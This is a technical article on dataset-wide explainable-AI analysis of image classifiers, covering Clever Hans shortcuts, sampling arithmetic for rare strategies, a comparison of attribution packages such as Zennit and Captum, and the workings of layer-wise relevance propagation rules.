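# Software for Studying Neural Network Strategies Across Whole Datasets

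## What single explanations leave out

Dataset-wide analysis is a way of studying what a trained neural network has learned. An analyst computes explanations for many of the network's predictions, groups similar ones, looks through the groups, and tests whether each reflects something the network does. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that develops methods for making machine learning models understandable to people. Dataset-wide analysis grew out of the narrower practice of explaining one prediction and looking at the resulting picture.

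### One photograph and its heatmap

An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each class on a fixed list. VGG-16, a widely used classifier, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, and outputs 1,000 class scores. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that connects pixels to scores. It adjusts the network's internal weights on labelled photographs until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The network has far too many weights for anyone to work out the rule by reading them.

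Suppose the photograph shows a lighthouse, and the network scores the class "lighthouse" highest. An attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature (here, each pixel), that measure how much each feature contributed to that one prediction. A heatmap displays the attribution as colours over the image. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) computed heatmaps of lighthouses with VGG-16 in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. In one of their colour schemes, pixels that count towards the class run from red to yellow, pixels that count against it are blue, and irrelevant pixels are black. Attribution methods can also score the network's internal units. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

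Suppose the lighthouse score is 10, and the attributions of the pixels add up to 7 for the tower, 4 for the lamp room, 0 for the sea and −1 for a tree in front of the tower. Together, these equal the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer, is designed to produce attributions with this property. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write it as R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x), where f(x) is the score for input x and each R is the attribution of one of its d features. Giving 4 to the tower and 7 to the lamp room would also satisfy the equation, but at most one of the two versions can be right about the network. The equation therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects what drives the output, a property researchers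 call faithfulness.

### From one prediction to the model's behaviour

A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write the first as e(f(x)) and the second as e(f), where f is the model and e is the explanation method. They reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that most of the methods explain single predictions.

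For a linear model, explaining one prediction comes close to explaining the whole model, because each feature has the same weight for every input. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare a linear and a nonlinear classifier that separate one species of iris from two others. The linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one uses different combinations of sepal width and length from flower to flower, so an explanation of its prediction for one flower may not hold for another. The same happens with photographs of ships, where the wheelhouse is a good indicator in some images and the sails or the bow in others.

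Averaging the heatmaps does not solve the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the average heatmap for ships peaks at the centre of the image, which reveals almost nothing about how the network recognises ships. If the model handles a share p₁ of the images in one way, with average heatmap m₁, a share p₂ in another way, with average heatmap m₂, and so on, then the overall average is p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …. A pattern behind 1% of the predictions therefore enters the average at a hundredth of its strength.

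A useful description therefore has to describe each pattern separately. A prediction strategy is a pattern of evidence that a model relies on for a recognisable group of inputs, such as "sails" for one group of ships. A list of strategies, with the share of predictions that rely on each, is a global description assembled from local explanations. It has an advantage over more abstract global methods. Anders and colleagues point out that those methods may show broadly how a model works but usually cannot identify individual defects in its decisions.

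### Clever Hans

The defect that has attracted most attention is named after Clever Hans, a horse that answered questions in arithmetic and reading by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early twentieth century. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. When he wore large blinders, 89% of his answers were correct while he could see the questioner and 6% while he certainly could not. The horse was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

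Two features of this investigation carry over to neural networks. First, Pfungst ran long series of tests, alternating between questioners who knew the answer and questioners who didn't, because the failures others had seen in single trials "could not claim objective validity". Second, he tested the cue he had observed. Questioners who suppressed the movement got wrong answers, and those who made it deliberately could control the tapping. In XAI this is called an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an activation or the training data to see whether the prediction changes.

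*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how the term "Clever Hans" is used in machine learning for models that rely on unintended shortcuts in the training data, and notes that writers seldom define it formally. Here, Clever Hans behaviour means only correct predictions that rest on a spurious cue instead of the object itself, as when a classifier recognises photographs of horses by a source tag printed on them. Accuracy on a test set will not reveal this behaviour if the test images carry the same cue, but the model will fail later on images without it.

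Not every odd strategy fits that definition. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that plays the video game Pinball. It scored above human level without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a high-scoring switch. This strategy works within the program's rules and doesn't rely on a spurious correlation. Whether it counts as a defect depends on what the analyst wanted the network to learn.

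### What a handful of heatmaps can miss

A single heatmap may show convincingly that a model relied on the tower for one lighthouse prediction, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for 95% of lighthouse predictions or for 5%. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) wrote in an earlier preprint of *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* that a user "may only guess" how individual heatmaps fit into the model's reasoning.

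Choosing the examples by hand makes the problem worse. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 33% of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it with anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that look reasonable and that researchers may have picked for that reason. The share was falling over the period, and 58% of the papers included some quantitative evaluation. Research on animals has a stricter norm. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, draws the lesson from Hans that whoever knows the right answer should not both ask the question and score the response. A researcher who selects the heatmaps and then judges that they look sensible is in a similar position to someone who does both.

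Random selection removes that bias, but a small sample can still miss a rare strategy. Suppose a strategy drives a share p of the predictions in a class, and an analyst draws n heatmaps at random. Each draw misses the strategy with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a strategy behind 1% of predictions and a sample of 50, the chance of missing it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To bring that chance below 5%, n has to exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298. For other values of p, a good rule of thumb is to draw 3/p heatmaps to reach the same 5% threshold.

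| Share of predictions the strategy drives | Chance that 50 random heatmaps all miss it | Heatmaps needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.001% | 14 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Even if 50 heatmaps from a class show no suspicious pattern, the network could still be using a suspicious strategy on almost 6% of that class, at the usual 95% confidence level.

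Each class needs its own sample, because heatmaps of lighthouses can't show how the network recognises ships. Twenty classes need about 6,000 heatmaps. The 1,000 classes of VGG-16 need about 299,000, which would take about 830 hours to view at ten seconds each. Small classes need slightly fewer, because each image is drawn only once. In a class of 500 where five images trigger the strategy, 225 heatmaps, nearly half the class, are enough.

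These figures are also optimistic. A strategy counts as found once a single example turns up, but an analyst could easily dismiss one strange heatmap. If the analyst needs three examples to see a pattern, a sample of 300 will contain fewer than three from a 1% strategy 42% of the time, and about 630 heatmaps are necessary. The figures also assume that the analyst recognises every example of the strategy. If the analyst recognises each one only with probability q, p × q replaces p in the formula, and the 299 heatmaps become 598 when q is one half.

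In the best-documented case of a missed strategy, the difficulty may well have been recognising it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had adapted a neural network to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. The network accepts only square images, so they padded the others at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly uniform blue, and the network learned to use it as evidence for the class. The researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and did not notice this. They found the strategy when they applied spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a procedure that clusters the attributions of many samples. Changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output, which is good evidence that the cue was real. A warm-coloured strip that looks like noise at the edge of one heatmap is much harder to overlook when it recurs across a whole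 cluster of aeroplanes. This is one case, reported by the procedure's inventors, and it does not establish how often clustering succeeds where inspection by hand fails.

### The stages of the work, and what each asks of software

The work has five stages: attribute, group, inspect, test and report. In the first stage, the software must run the model on every sample, compute an attribution for the chosen class, and store the result with the sample and its label. It must use the same settings for every sample, or later differences between groups may come from the settings. Storing one four-byte score per pixel for a million images of VGG-16's input size takes about 200 gigabytes.

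Grouping requires a measure of similarity between attributions and a clustering algorithm that uses it. There is rarely one obviously correct number of clusters, so analysts try many settings. Good software saves intermediate results so that changing a setting does not restart the whole computation. Some methods group predictions by concepts instead of by pixels. Concepts are human-recognisable properties that a unit or direction inside the network responds to.

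At the inspection stage, a person has to decide what the members of a cluster have in common. To do this, they need a viewer that links each point to its source image and heatmap, shown side by side. Without those links, they have to match plots to files by hand.

A distinct cluster is only a hint, so analysts need to test the suspected cue by intervening, for example by removing it, adding it to images of another class, or retraining without it. Anders and colleagues planted a cue in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, by adding a two-by-two-pixel grey square to half the training images of one class. They then put the square on the opposing class in the test images. Models trained on the marked images were consistently less accurate than control models, which showed that they had learned the cue. But the clusters of their attributions were considerably easier to separate only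 in some of the settings, so an analyst who trusted the clusters alone would have missed some of the affected models.

Finally, a report should state how many samples the analyst examined, how many fell into each group, and how many predictions changed under the intervention. It should also record the model, the attribution settings, the clustering settings and the software versions, so that others can get the same result when they rerun the analysis or use other software. People often forget to record these details, but software can save them automatically.

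None of this strictly requires specialised packages. Anders and colleagues, who offer one package each for attribution, grouping and inspection, acknowledge that a general-purpose library such as Scikit-Learn could run the same clustering. They argue that analysts would then have to program the missing steps and the connection to a viewer. They have an interest in that argument, but it is reasonable, because every hand-written connection between stages can attach heatmaps to the wrong images. Their packages leave the interventions largely to the analyst's code.

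### Why grouping cannot repair a bad explanation

Clustering software works on attributions and does not run the model, so any errors in the attributions carry over into the clusters. Averaging 300 heatmaps reduces random error by a factor of about 17, but it does not reduce an error that recurs in every heatmap.

Adebayo and co-workers, cited by Nauta and colleagues, showed that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information about the classifier. If an analyst clustered a thousand such heatmaps, the software would probably sort the photographs by shape, with tall towers in one group and low buildings in another. Another laboratory could reproduce these tidy groups, but they would describe the photographs rather than the model. Inspecting the heatmaps by eye does little to prevent this mistake, because a heatmap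 that looks wrong may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, and one that looks right may only match what the viewer expected.

Interventions do better because they test the model directly. If a cluster suggests that the network relies on a watermark, but erasing the watermark leaves the scores unchanged, that is evidence against the explanation. However, an analyst can only test the cues that the attributions highlight. If the method never marks a cue that the network uses, the recognition probability q in the sampling formula is zero, and the chance of missing the strategy stays at 100% no matter how many heatmaps the software computes.

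## Choosing attribution software

Clustering cannot correct bad attributions, so the choice of attribution package limits what an analyst can find later. Several packages can produce a heatmap with a few lines of code, and their heatmaps often look alike. The packages differ more in which models they support, which methods they offer, and how much control they give the user over those methods.

### What to check in a package

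The choice usually depends mostly on the model's backend, the machine-learning library in which it runs. This is most often PyTorch or TensorFlow (many people use TensorFlow through a simpler interface called Keras). Methods that look inside a network have to connect to its backend, so a package written for PyTorch normally can't be used on a Keras model. A package may also restrict how the model is written. Zennit, a PyTorch package centred on LRP, requires every part of the model, including the activation functions, to use PyTorch's standard building block, the Module. If an activation function is written as a plain function call, someone has to rewrite that line before using Zennit.

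Control over individual layers matters most for LRP, which has many redistribution rules. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 to pass back to two inputs, which contributed 3 and −2 to its value. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions, with a small constant ε in the denominator to keep the division stable, so the inputs receive about 3 and −2. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives them 1 and 0. Anders and colleagues recommend different rules for different depths of an image network, which is possible only if the package lets the user assign rules to individual layers.

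The type of data can also rule out a package. An LRP implementation may handle photographs well but have no rule for the one-dimensional convolutions common in networks for time series.

Tests are important because a programming error in an attribution method can still produce a plausible heatmap. The better packages use continuous integration, where a server reruns the tests whenever a developer changes the code. Documentation can also be wrong. According to the *LRP* page in the manual for Captum, another PyTorch package, the attributions for a prediction add up to 1. But Captum's source code multiplies them by the model's output, so if the model's output for "lighthouse" is 10, they should add up to about 10. Adding up the attributions for one image shows which total is right for the installed version.

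An attribution package needs maintenance to keep working as its backend changes. Release dates are a rough guide to whether it's maintained, but a year without a release doesn't mean that developers have abandoned it. Captum's two latest releases, for example, came after gaps of nearly 16 and nearly 13 months, according to the *captum* page on piwheels, a third-party package index.

### Four families of method

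Anders and colleagues sort attribution methods into four families, and few packages cover all of them.

Perturbation methods change part of the input and record how the output changes. In occlusion, the software covers one patch of the image at a time. If the lighthouse score falls from 10 to 6 when a grey square hides the lamp room, the lamp room gets an attribution of 4. These methods need only the model's outputs, but they are slow because every patch requires another run of the model. Part of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar grey square.

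Gradient methods use the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score would change if the feature changed slightly. The derivative is misleading when a feature has already had its full effect. Suppose the score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though the score depends entirely on x. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the average derivative is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, the whole score. SmoothGrad, another gradient method, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

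Decomposition methods such as LRP and DeepLIFT divide the score among the units of the last layer, then divide each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the input. They are fast enough for large datasets, but the software needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each. This family overlaps with the gradient methods. In a demonstration on Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067 for the three inputs of a tiny network. DeepLIFT is faster, but Captum's version doesn't support every activation function.

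Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. LIME, a popular example, hides various regions of an image, records the network's score for each variant, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the attributions. Like perturbation methods, LIME needs only the network's outputs. The results can be hard to interpret. In *VitrAI*, Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues (2021) tried LIME on seven photographs of cars. It highlighted irrelevant background in four of them, and the researchers could not tell whether the classifier, the explanation method or something else was responsible.

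### Six packages compared

Anders and colleagues compared their own package, Zennit, with Captum, iNNvestigate, TorchRay and DeepExplain. Their comparison doesn't include Xplique. *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a TensorFlow library with more than 14 attribution methods for images, tabular data and time series. Xplique also includes metrics for evaluating attributions and tools for studying concepts. The table below draws on both papers and information from the Zennit and Captum projects.

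| Package | Backend | Families of method | Control over LRP rules | Documentation and tests | Version and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | Perturbation, gradient, decomposition | Many rules, ready-made combinations, custom rules | Full documentation, tutorials, automated tests | 1.0.0; under active development |
| Captum | PyTorch | All four | Epsilon by default; user can set other rules layer by layer | Full documentation, tutorials, automated tests | 0.9.0, released 17 April 2026 |
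| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | Gradient, decomposition | Ready-made combinations; custom rules take much work | Short usage guide, reference, tutorials, automated tests | No TensorFlow 2 support in 2021 |
| Xplique | TensorFlow, with interfaces to PyTorch and scikit-learn | Perturbation, gradient, surrogate | No LRP among the methods cited | Example notebooks | Paper from 2022 |
| TorchRay | PyTorch | All four | No LRP | Usage guide, examples, benchmarks | Unmaintained since October 2019 |
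| DeepExplain | TensorFlow/Keras | Perturbation, gradient, decomposition | Epsilon only | Short usage guide, examples, automated tests | Unmaintained since August 2020 |

The table's entries on the state of iNNvestigate and Xplique are several years old, so anyone considering either package should check its latest release first. The table leaves out Quantus and OpenXAI, which focus on evaluating explanations rather than computing them.

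Licences may matter to companies. Captum (BSD) and Xplique (MIT) have permissive licences. Zennit's licence, the LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the package to make its source code available.

### Does Captum support only the epsilon rule?

Zennit's developers wrote the published comparison, and they acknowledge that its columns focus on what Zennit is for. A comparison based on the number of methods would favour Captum. The focus on Zennit's purpose is reasonable in a paper about LRP software, but it makes the developers' claims about Captum's LRP worth checking. They claim that Captum supports only the epsilon rule and has no interface for custom rules or for assigning rules to parts of a model.

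Captum lets users choose a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rule for each layer by setting its `module.rule` attribute, according to documentation from just over a week before release 0.9.0. It applies a default only to layers where the user hasn't set a rule. Captum also includes rules other than epsilon, such as a gamma rule that SoftwareMill's separate explanation package, *foxai*, imports. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and Anders and colleagues use it for convolutional layers.

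It is less certain that all of Captum's rules are correct. In January 2024 a user reported on GitHub that the rule called `Alpha1_Beta0_Rule` departs from the published formula. For inputs with value a and weight w, the published rule shares out relevance in proportion to the positive part of a × w. According to the report, Captum instead removes the negative weights and then multiplies by a. The two versions agree whenever a is zero or positive, which is always the case after a ReLU activation function. But if a unit has one input with a = 1 and w = 1, and another with a = −1 and w = −3, the products are 1 and 3. The published rule then gives the second input 75% of the relevance, while the version in the report gives it none. The problem would therefore mostly affect layers that receive negative values, such as a first layer that reads normalised pixels.

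Captum has a more serious problem for dataset-wide work, at least in its source code from before release 0.9.0. At the end of every call, the program deletes the rules of all layers, including any the user has set. At the next call, each layer with a default gets the epsilon rule, without a warning. If the code behaves as written, an analyst who sets gamma rules once and then processes 10,000 images in batches of 100 will get gamma attributions for the first 100 images and epsilon attributions for the other 9,900. A clustering algorithm could easily separate the first batch from the rest, and the analyst might mistake that cluster for a prediction strategy. Setting the rules again before each batch avoids this. To check whether the installed version has the problem, the analyst can set the rules once, run the same batch twice, and compare the attributions.

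Captum does have per-layer rules, contrary to what Anders and colleagues say, but they are right that using LRP well takes more work in Captum than in Zennit. Captum's defaults are all the epsilon rule, and a layer type without a default, such as a one-dimensional convolution, stops the program with an error. The user has to choose a rule for each layer by hand. In Zennit, a single setting selects a combination of rules. Zennit can also temporarily merge batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, into their neighbours. This often improves LRP attributions, and Captum has no equivalent.

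### What an abandoned package costs

Research software can quickly go out of use. Anders and colleagues describe TorchRay as unmaintained since October 2019 and DeepExplain since August 2020. Code like this may still run, but nobody is likely to correct its errors, support new kinds of layer or adapt it when the backend changes.

The problem is worse when the backend itself is discontinued. The LRP Toolbox, an early package with a good range of LRP rules, worked with the deep learning library Caffe, which was discontinued in 2018. The toolbox is no longer maintained either. A scientist with a Caffe model now has to either keep an old computing environment running or move the model to another backend and check that it still gives the same outputs.

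A major new version of a backend that is still maintained can cause similar trouble. When Hanussek and colleagues built a web service to demonstrate four explanation methods, they found that iNNvestigate did not support TensorFlow 2. They warned that users might have to retrain existing models to make them compatible. Retraining may be acceptable for a demonstration but not for an audit, because the new network could have the same accuracy and still rely on different cues. Its attributions would then not explain the original network's decisions.

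Well-maintained packages also have drawbacks. Captum 0.9.0 needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, so a project tied to older versions has to use an older Captum. Developers may also remove features. A January 2026 paper by Anders and colleagues compares their viewer with Captum Insights, a web interface for browsing attributions that Captum's developers retired after release 0.8.0. Such changes are another reason to record software versions, including those of the backend and Python.

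### Recommendations for three common cases

Zennit is the best choice for using LRP on an image network in PyTorch. Its ready-made combinations of rules make it easier to treat every image in the same way. Captum is better for comparing methods from all four families, or for a model that doesn't meet Zennit's requirements and would be hard to rewrite. For such a model, integrated gradients is a sensible starting point because it doesn't need a rule for each layer. Both packages use PyTorch, so an analyst can apply them to the same trained network. There is little reason to start a new project with TorchRay.

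For a legacy Keras model, the first step is to find out which version of TensorFlow it needs. If it needs TensorFlow 1, the safest option is to run iNNvestigate on the unmodified model in a copy of its original environment. If it runs in TensorFlow 2, Xplique is a good candidate for methods other than LRP, while iNNvestigate is worth considering only if its current release supports that version. To use Zennit, the analyst must transfer the weights to PyTorch and should then run both versions of the model on the same few hundred inputs to confirm that the scores match. DeepExplain is hard to justify in any of these situations.

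If an analyst can see only a model's outputs, as with a commercial service that returns scores for uploaded images, LRP and integrated gradients cannot be used. The analyst needs perturbation or surrogate methods, and Captum offers both. Its occlusion method can call any function that returns scores, including one that sends images to a remote server.

The main constraint is then the number of queries. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel image with separate 16 by 16 patches takes 14 × 14 = 196 queries, so 10,000 images take 1.96 million. At 20 queries a second, that is about 27 hours. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels would locate a small watermark more precisely, but they take four times as long. A random sample is a sensible place to start. With the larger patches, the sample of 299 suggested earlier for finding a 1% strategy takes about 49 minutes, but it will probably contain too few examples of the strategy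 for a clustering algorithm to separate them from the rest.

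## Computing and checking attributions for a whole dataset

An analyst who can see inside a network does not need hundreds of queries per image. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LRP takes about as long as one backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, and that a graphics processor can explain hundreds of predictions per second. At 200 per second, 10,000 images take 50 seconds, compared with 27 hours for the remote service. At this speed, an analyst can also easily produce a large number of attributions with unsuitable settings, so they should know what LRP's rules do and test a sample of the attributions before grouping them.

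### How the rules divide relevance

LRP assigns a starting relevance to the output unit for one class, then works backward through the network. In many image networks, a unit multiplies each input aⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes on the sum z if it is positive. The product aⱼwⱼ is the contribution of input j. A rule determines how much of the unit's relevance R goes to each input. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares from each of them.

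The unit from the earlier example has contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1. Suppose its inputs are 1 and 2, its weights are 3 and −1, and it has no bias, so z = 1. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Relevance for input j | Result for the two inputs | Total | Reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | aⱼwⱼR / z | 3 and −2 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
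| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | aⱼwⱼR / (z + ε·sign(z)) | 2.4 and −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | aⱼ(wⱼ + γwⱼ⁺)R / Σ aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| z-plus | aⱼwⱼ⁺R / Σ aᵢwᵢ⁺ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.67 and 2 |

The basic rule can produce very large values when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.4, z would be only 0.2, and the two inputs would get attributions of 15 and −14. The epsilon rule reduces these to about 6.7 and −6.2, and the gamma rule to about 1.9 and −0.9. In a deep network, these swings build up from layer to layer. Anders and colleagues note that using the basic rule throughout a network amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, which gives noisy heatmaps.

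The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two parts by α and β. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs in the example get 2 and −1. Papers differ on the sign of β. Anders and colleagues list the setting as α = 2 and β = −1, while their software uses β = 1, so a reader can easily copy the wrong value.

LRP attributions are meant to add up to the starting relevance because each unit passes on as much relevance as it has, a principle called conservation. In practice this holds only approximately. The epsilon rule absorbs some relevance by design, 0.2 in the example, and ten layers that each absorbed a fifth would leave only about 11% for the pixels. Biases also take a share. With a bias of 1, z in the example would be 2, and the basic rule would give the inputs 1.5 and −1, so half of the relevance would go to the bias. Zennit can set biases to zero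 while it computes relevance, which restores the values 3 and −2. The total is then correct only because the bias's share is assigned to the inputs.

The last column of the table is based on a theoretical account of LRP in the chapter by Samek and colleagues. Each rule in effect compares the actual inputs with a set of reference inputs and multiplies the change in each input by its weight. For the gamma rule, the first input drops from 1 to 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the second drops from 2 to 1.5, which gives 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. The basic rule compares the actual inputs with zeros, which may be far from anything the layer normally processes, and Samek and colleagues see this as a reason for its noisy results. At the epsilon rule's reference inputs, z is still 0.2, which is the relevance that the rule absorbs. The z-plus rule has the nearest reference, but it holds the second input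 fixed, so the heatmap omits the evidence against the class.

### Where the gamma rule belongs

Anders and colleagues are unclear about which layers should use the gamma rule. In their recommendations, they justify the rule with a remark about a network's lower layers, which are near the input, but they assign it to convolutional layers "close to the output". They cite a chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as their source.

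Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), an online guide that he updated in 2019 to cover the chapter's method, includes code that follows the chapter's strategy for choosing rules for VGG-16. This network has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. Counting from the input, the code applies a special pixel rule to the first convolutional layer, the gamma rule to the next six, the epsilon rule to the last six, and the basic rule to the dense layers.

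"Close to the output" is almost certainly a slip, because other sources also place the gamma rule near the input. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the manual for an LRP package in Julia, describes gamma as common on lower layers and epsilon as common on middle layers, and Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* places the basic rule on upper layers. Samek and colleagues also recommend gamma for the lower convolutional layers. They argue that after many convolutions it is hard to tell whether a single pixel counted for or against a class, and that favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels instead.

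This order is only a starting point for image classifiers. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. On a network that answers questions about images, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did best, although it is not selective enough on typical image classifiers.

### How Zennit replaces gradients with relevance

Montavon's guide breaks each layer's calculation into four steps. For the gamma rule in the example, they are:

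1. Run the layer forward with the modified weights, 6 and −1. The result is 6 − 2 = 4.
2. Divide the unit's relevance by this result. The quotient is 0.25.
3. Multiply the quotient by each modified weight, which gives 1.5 and −0.25.
4. Multiply these by the inputs, 1 and 2. The relevance is 1.5 and −0.5.

The third step is the calculation that PyTorch performs when it passes a gradient back through a layer, so LRP can use PyTorch's gradient computation. Zennit does this with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs at fixed points, such as just before a layer processes its input or when a gradient comes back.

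Zennit inserts an identity operation before each layer and attaches a hook to that operation. Another hook, at the layer's output, stores the relevance that arrives from the layer above. When the backward pass reaches the identity operation, Zennit applies the layer's rule to the stored relevance and overwrites the gradient with the result. PyTorch passes this result to the next layer down, and the "gradient" that reaches the pixels is the attribution. Removing the hooks restores the network's normal gradients.

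A composite is a list that assigns rules to layers by type, name or position. Zennit copies the first matching rule for each layer. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* warns that a layer without a matching rule keeps its ordinary gradient. For some operations this is correct. In a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several values, the ordinary gradient sends everything to that value, as Zennit intends. (Montavon instead treats max pooling as averaging, so the two programs can give different heatmaps even with the same rules.)

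For other operations, the ordinary gradient breaks conservation without raising an error. After training, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each value by a fixed scale and adds a fixed shift, so if the scale is 2, the ordinary gradient doubles the relevance. Canonizers avoid this by temporarily rewriting the model in an equivalent form. One of them merges batch normalisation layers, as mentioned earlier. In the example, merging a layer with a scale of 2 and a shift of 0 would change the weights to 6 and −2 and the output to 2, and the basic rule would again give 3 and −2.

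Another canonizer handles ResNets, networks in which a block's input is added to its output. The ordinary gradient of an addition passes the full relevance to both branches, doubling the total. The canonizer replaces the addition with an explicit Sum layer, so a composite can assign it a rule that splits the relevance in proportion to each branch's contribution. If the branches contribute 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25% of the relevance.

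Canonizers change the model's weights while they are active. According to Zennit's documentation, saving the model during that time stores the modified version. Some rules also change weights briefly during the backward pass, so two threads that share one model can interfere with each other. Separate processes, each with its own copy of the model, are safer for a large run.

### A run with EpsilonGammaBox

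EpsilonGammaBox is a ready-made composite for image networks. It uses the epsilon rule for dense layers, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers, and the box rule for the first layer. Zennit's project page has an example program that applies it to VGG-16 with batch normalisation. The program first creates a canonizer that merges the batch normalisation layers, then passes it to the composite along with the lowest and highest possible pixel values, −3 and 3. It passes the model and the composite to an "attributor", which runs the forward and backward passes. Finally, it calls the attributor with an image and a row of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The attributor returns the class scores and a relevance value for each of the image's 150,528 numbers.

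As printed, the example runs an untrained network on random noise, so it shows only that the installation works. For a real run, the analyst has to load trained weights, prepare the photographs exactly as in training, and switch the model to evaluation mode so that batch normalisation uses the means and variances stored during training.

The pixel bounds also affect the attributions. The gamma rule assumes non-negative inputs, but pixels can be negative after the usual preprocessing, so the first layer uses the box rule instead. This rule replaces the contribution xw of a pixel value x with xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻, where l and h are the lowest and highest possible values, w⁺ = max(0, w) and w⁻ = min(0, w). For a positive weight, this equals w(x − l), so the rule measures how far the pixel lies above the minimum. With the preprocessing in Montavon's guide, red values range from −2.12 to 2.25, green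 from −2.04 to 2.43 and blue from −1.80 to 2.64. A black pixel then has a red value of −2.12 and contributes nothing through a positive weight. With the example's bound of −3, it contributes 0.88w. Loose bounds can therefore put relevance on black borders, which is a problem when testing whether a network uses borders. Zennit accepts separate bounds for each colour.

EpsilonGammaBox also differs from the strategy in Montavon's guide. On VGG-16, it applies gamma to the upper six convolutional layers as well, and it uses epsilon instead of the basic rule for the dense layers. To follow the guide more closely, an analyst can put rules for named layers ahead of the ready-made composite, and Zennit will use the first match. The size of epsilon needs checking too, because Montavon sets it to a quarter of the typical size of z in the layer, while a composite in Zennit's documentation uses a fixed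 0.000001, so small that the result will usually be almost the same as with the basic rule.

The starting relevance also differs. Montavon starts from the class score, which is 11.03 for a photograph of a castle. The Zennit example starts from 1, so its attributions should add up to about 1 for every image. All the rules are proportional to R, so multiplying a finished Zennit attribution by the class score puts it on Montavon's scale.

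The difference matters when the score is negative. Suppose a class has a score of −2, from contributions of 1 and −3. Starting from 1, the basic rule gives −0.5 and 1.5, so evidence for the class appears negative and evidence against it appears positive. Starting from the score, the rule gives 1 and −3, which have the correct signs. The highest of 1,000 scores is rarely negative, but the correct class may well have a negative score when the network gets an image wrong.

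### Settings for the full run

The analyst first chooses which class to explain. Samek and colleagues normally explain the predicted class, but suggest the correct class for investigating wrong predictions. If a network mistakes a horse for a cow, the attribution for "cow" shows what led to the error, while the attribution for "horse" shows what still counted as evidence for a horse. The two options are identical for correct predictions, which are the ones that matter for Clever Hans behaviour, so at 90% accuracy they differ for one image in ten. In either case, the analyst should later group the images by the class that the attribution explains. Otherwise, a group of "horse" images will contain some heatmaps for cows, which may form their own cluster.

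The next decision is how much detail to keep. Adding up the attributions for each pixel's three colour values reduces 150,528 numbers per image to 50,176 and preserves the total. Adding them up over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels leaves 784, which makes clustering much faster. But positive and negative relevance can cancel within a block, and a narrow watermark may cover only a small part of one. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancelling but loses the distinction between evidence for and against the class. It is best to store the unpooled attributions if there is room, because pooling is irreversible.

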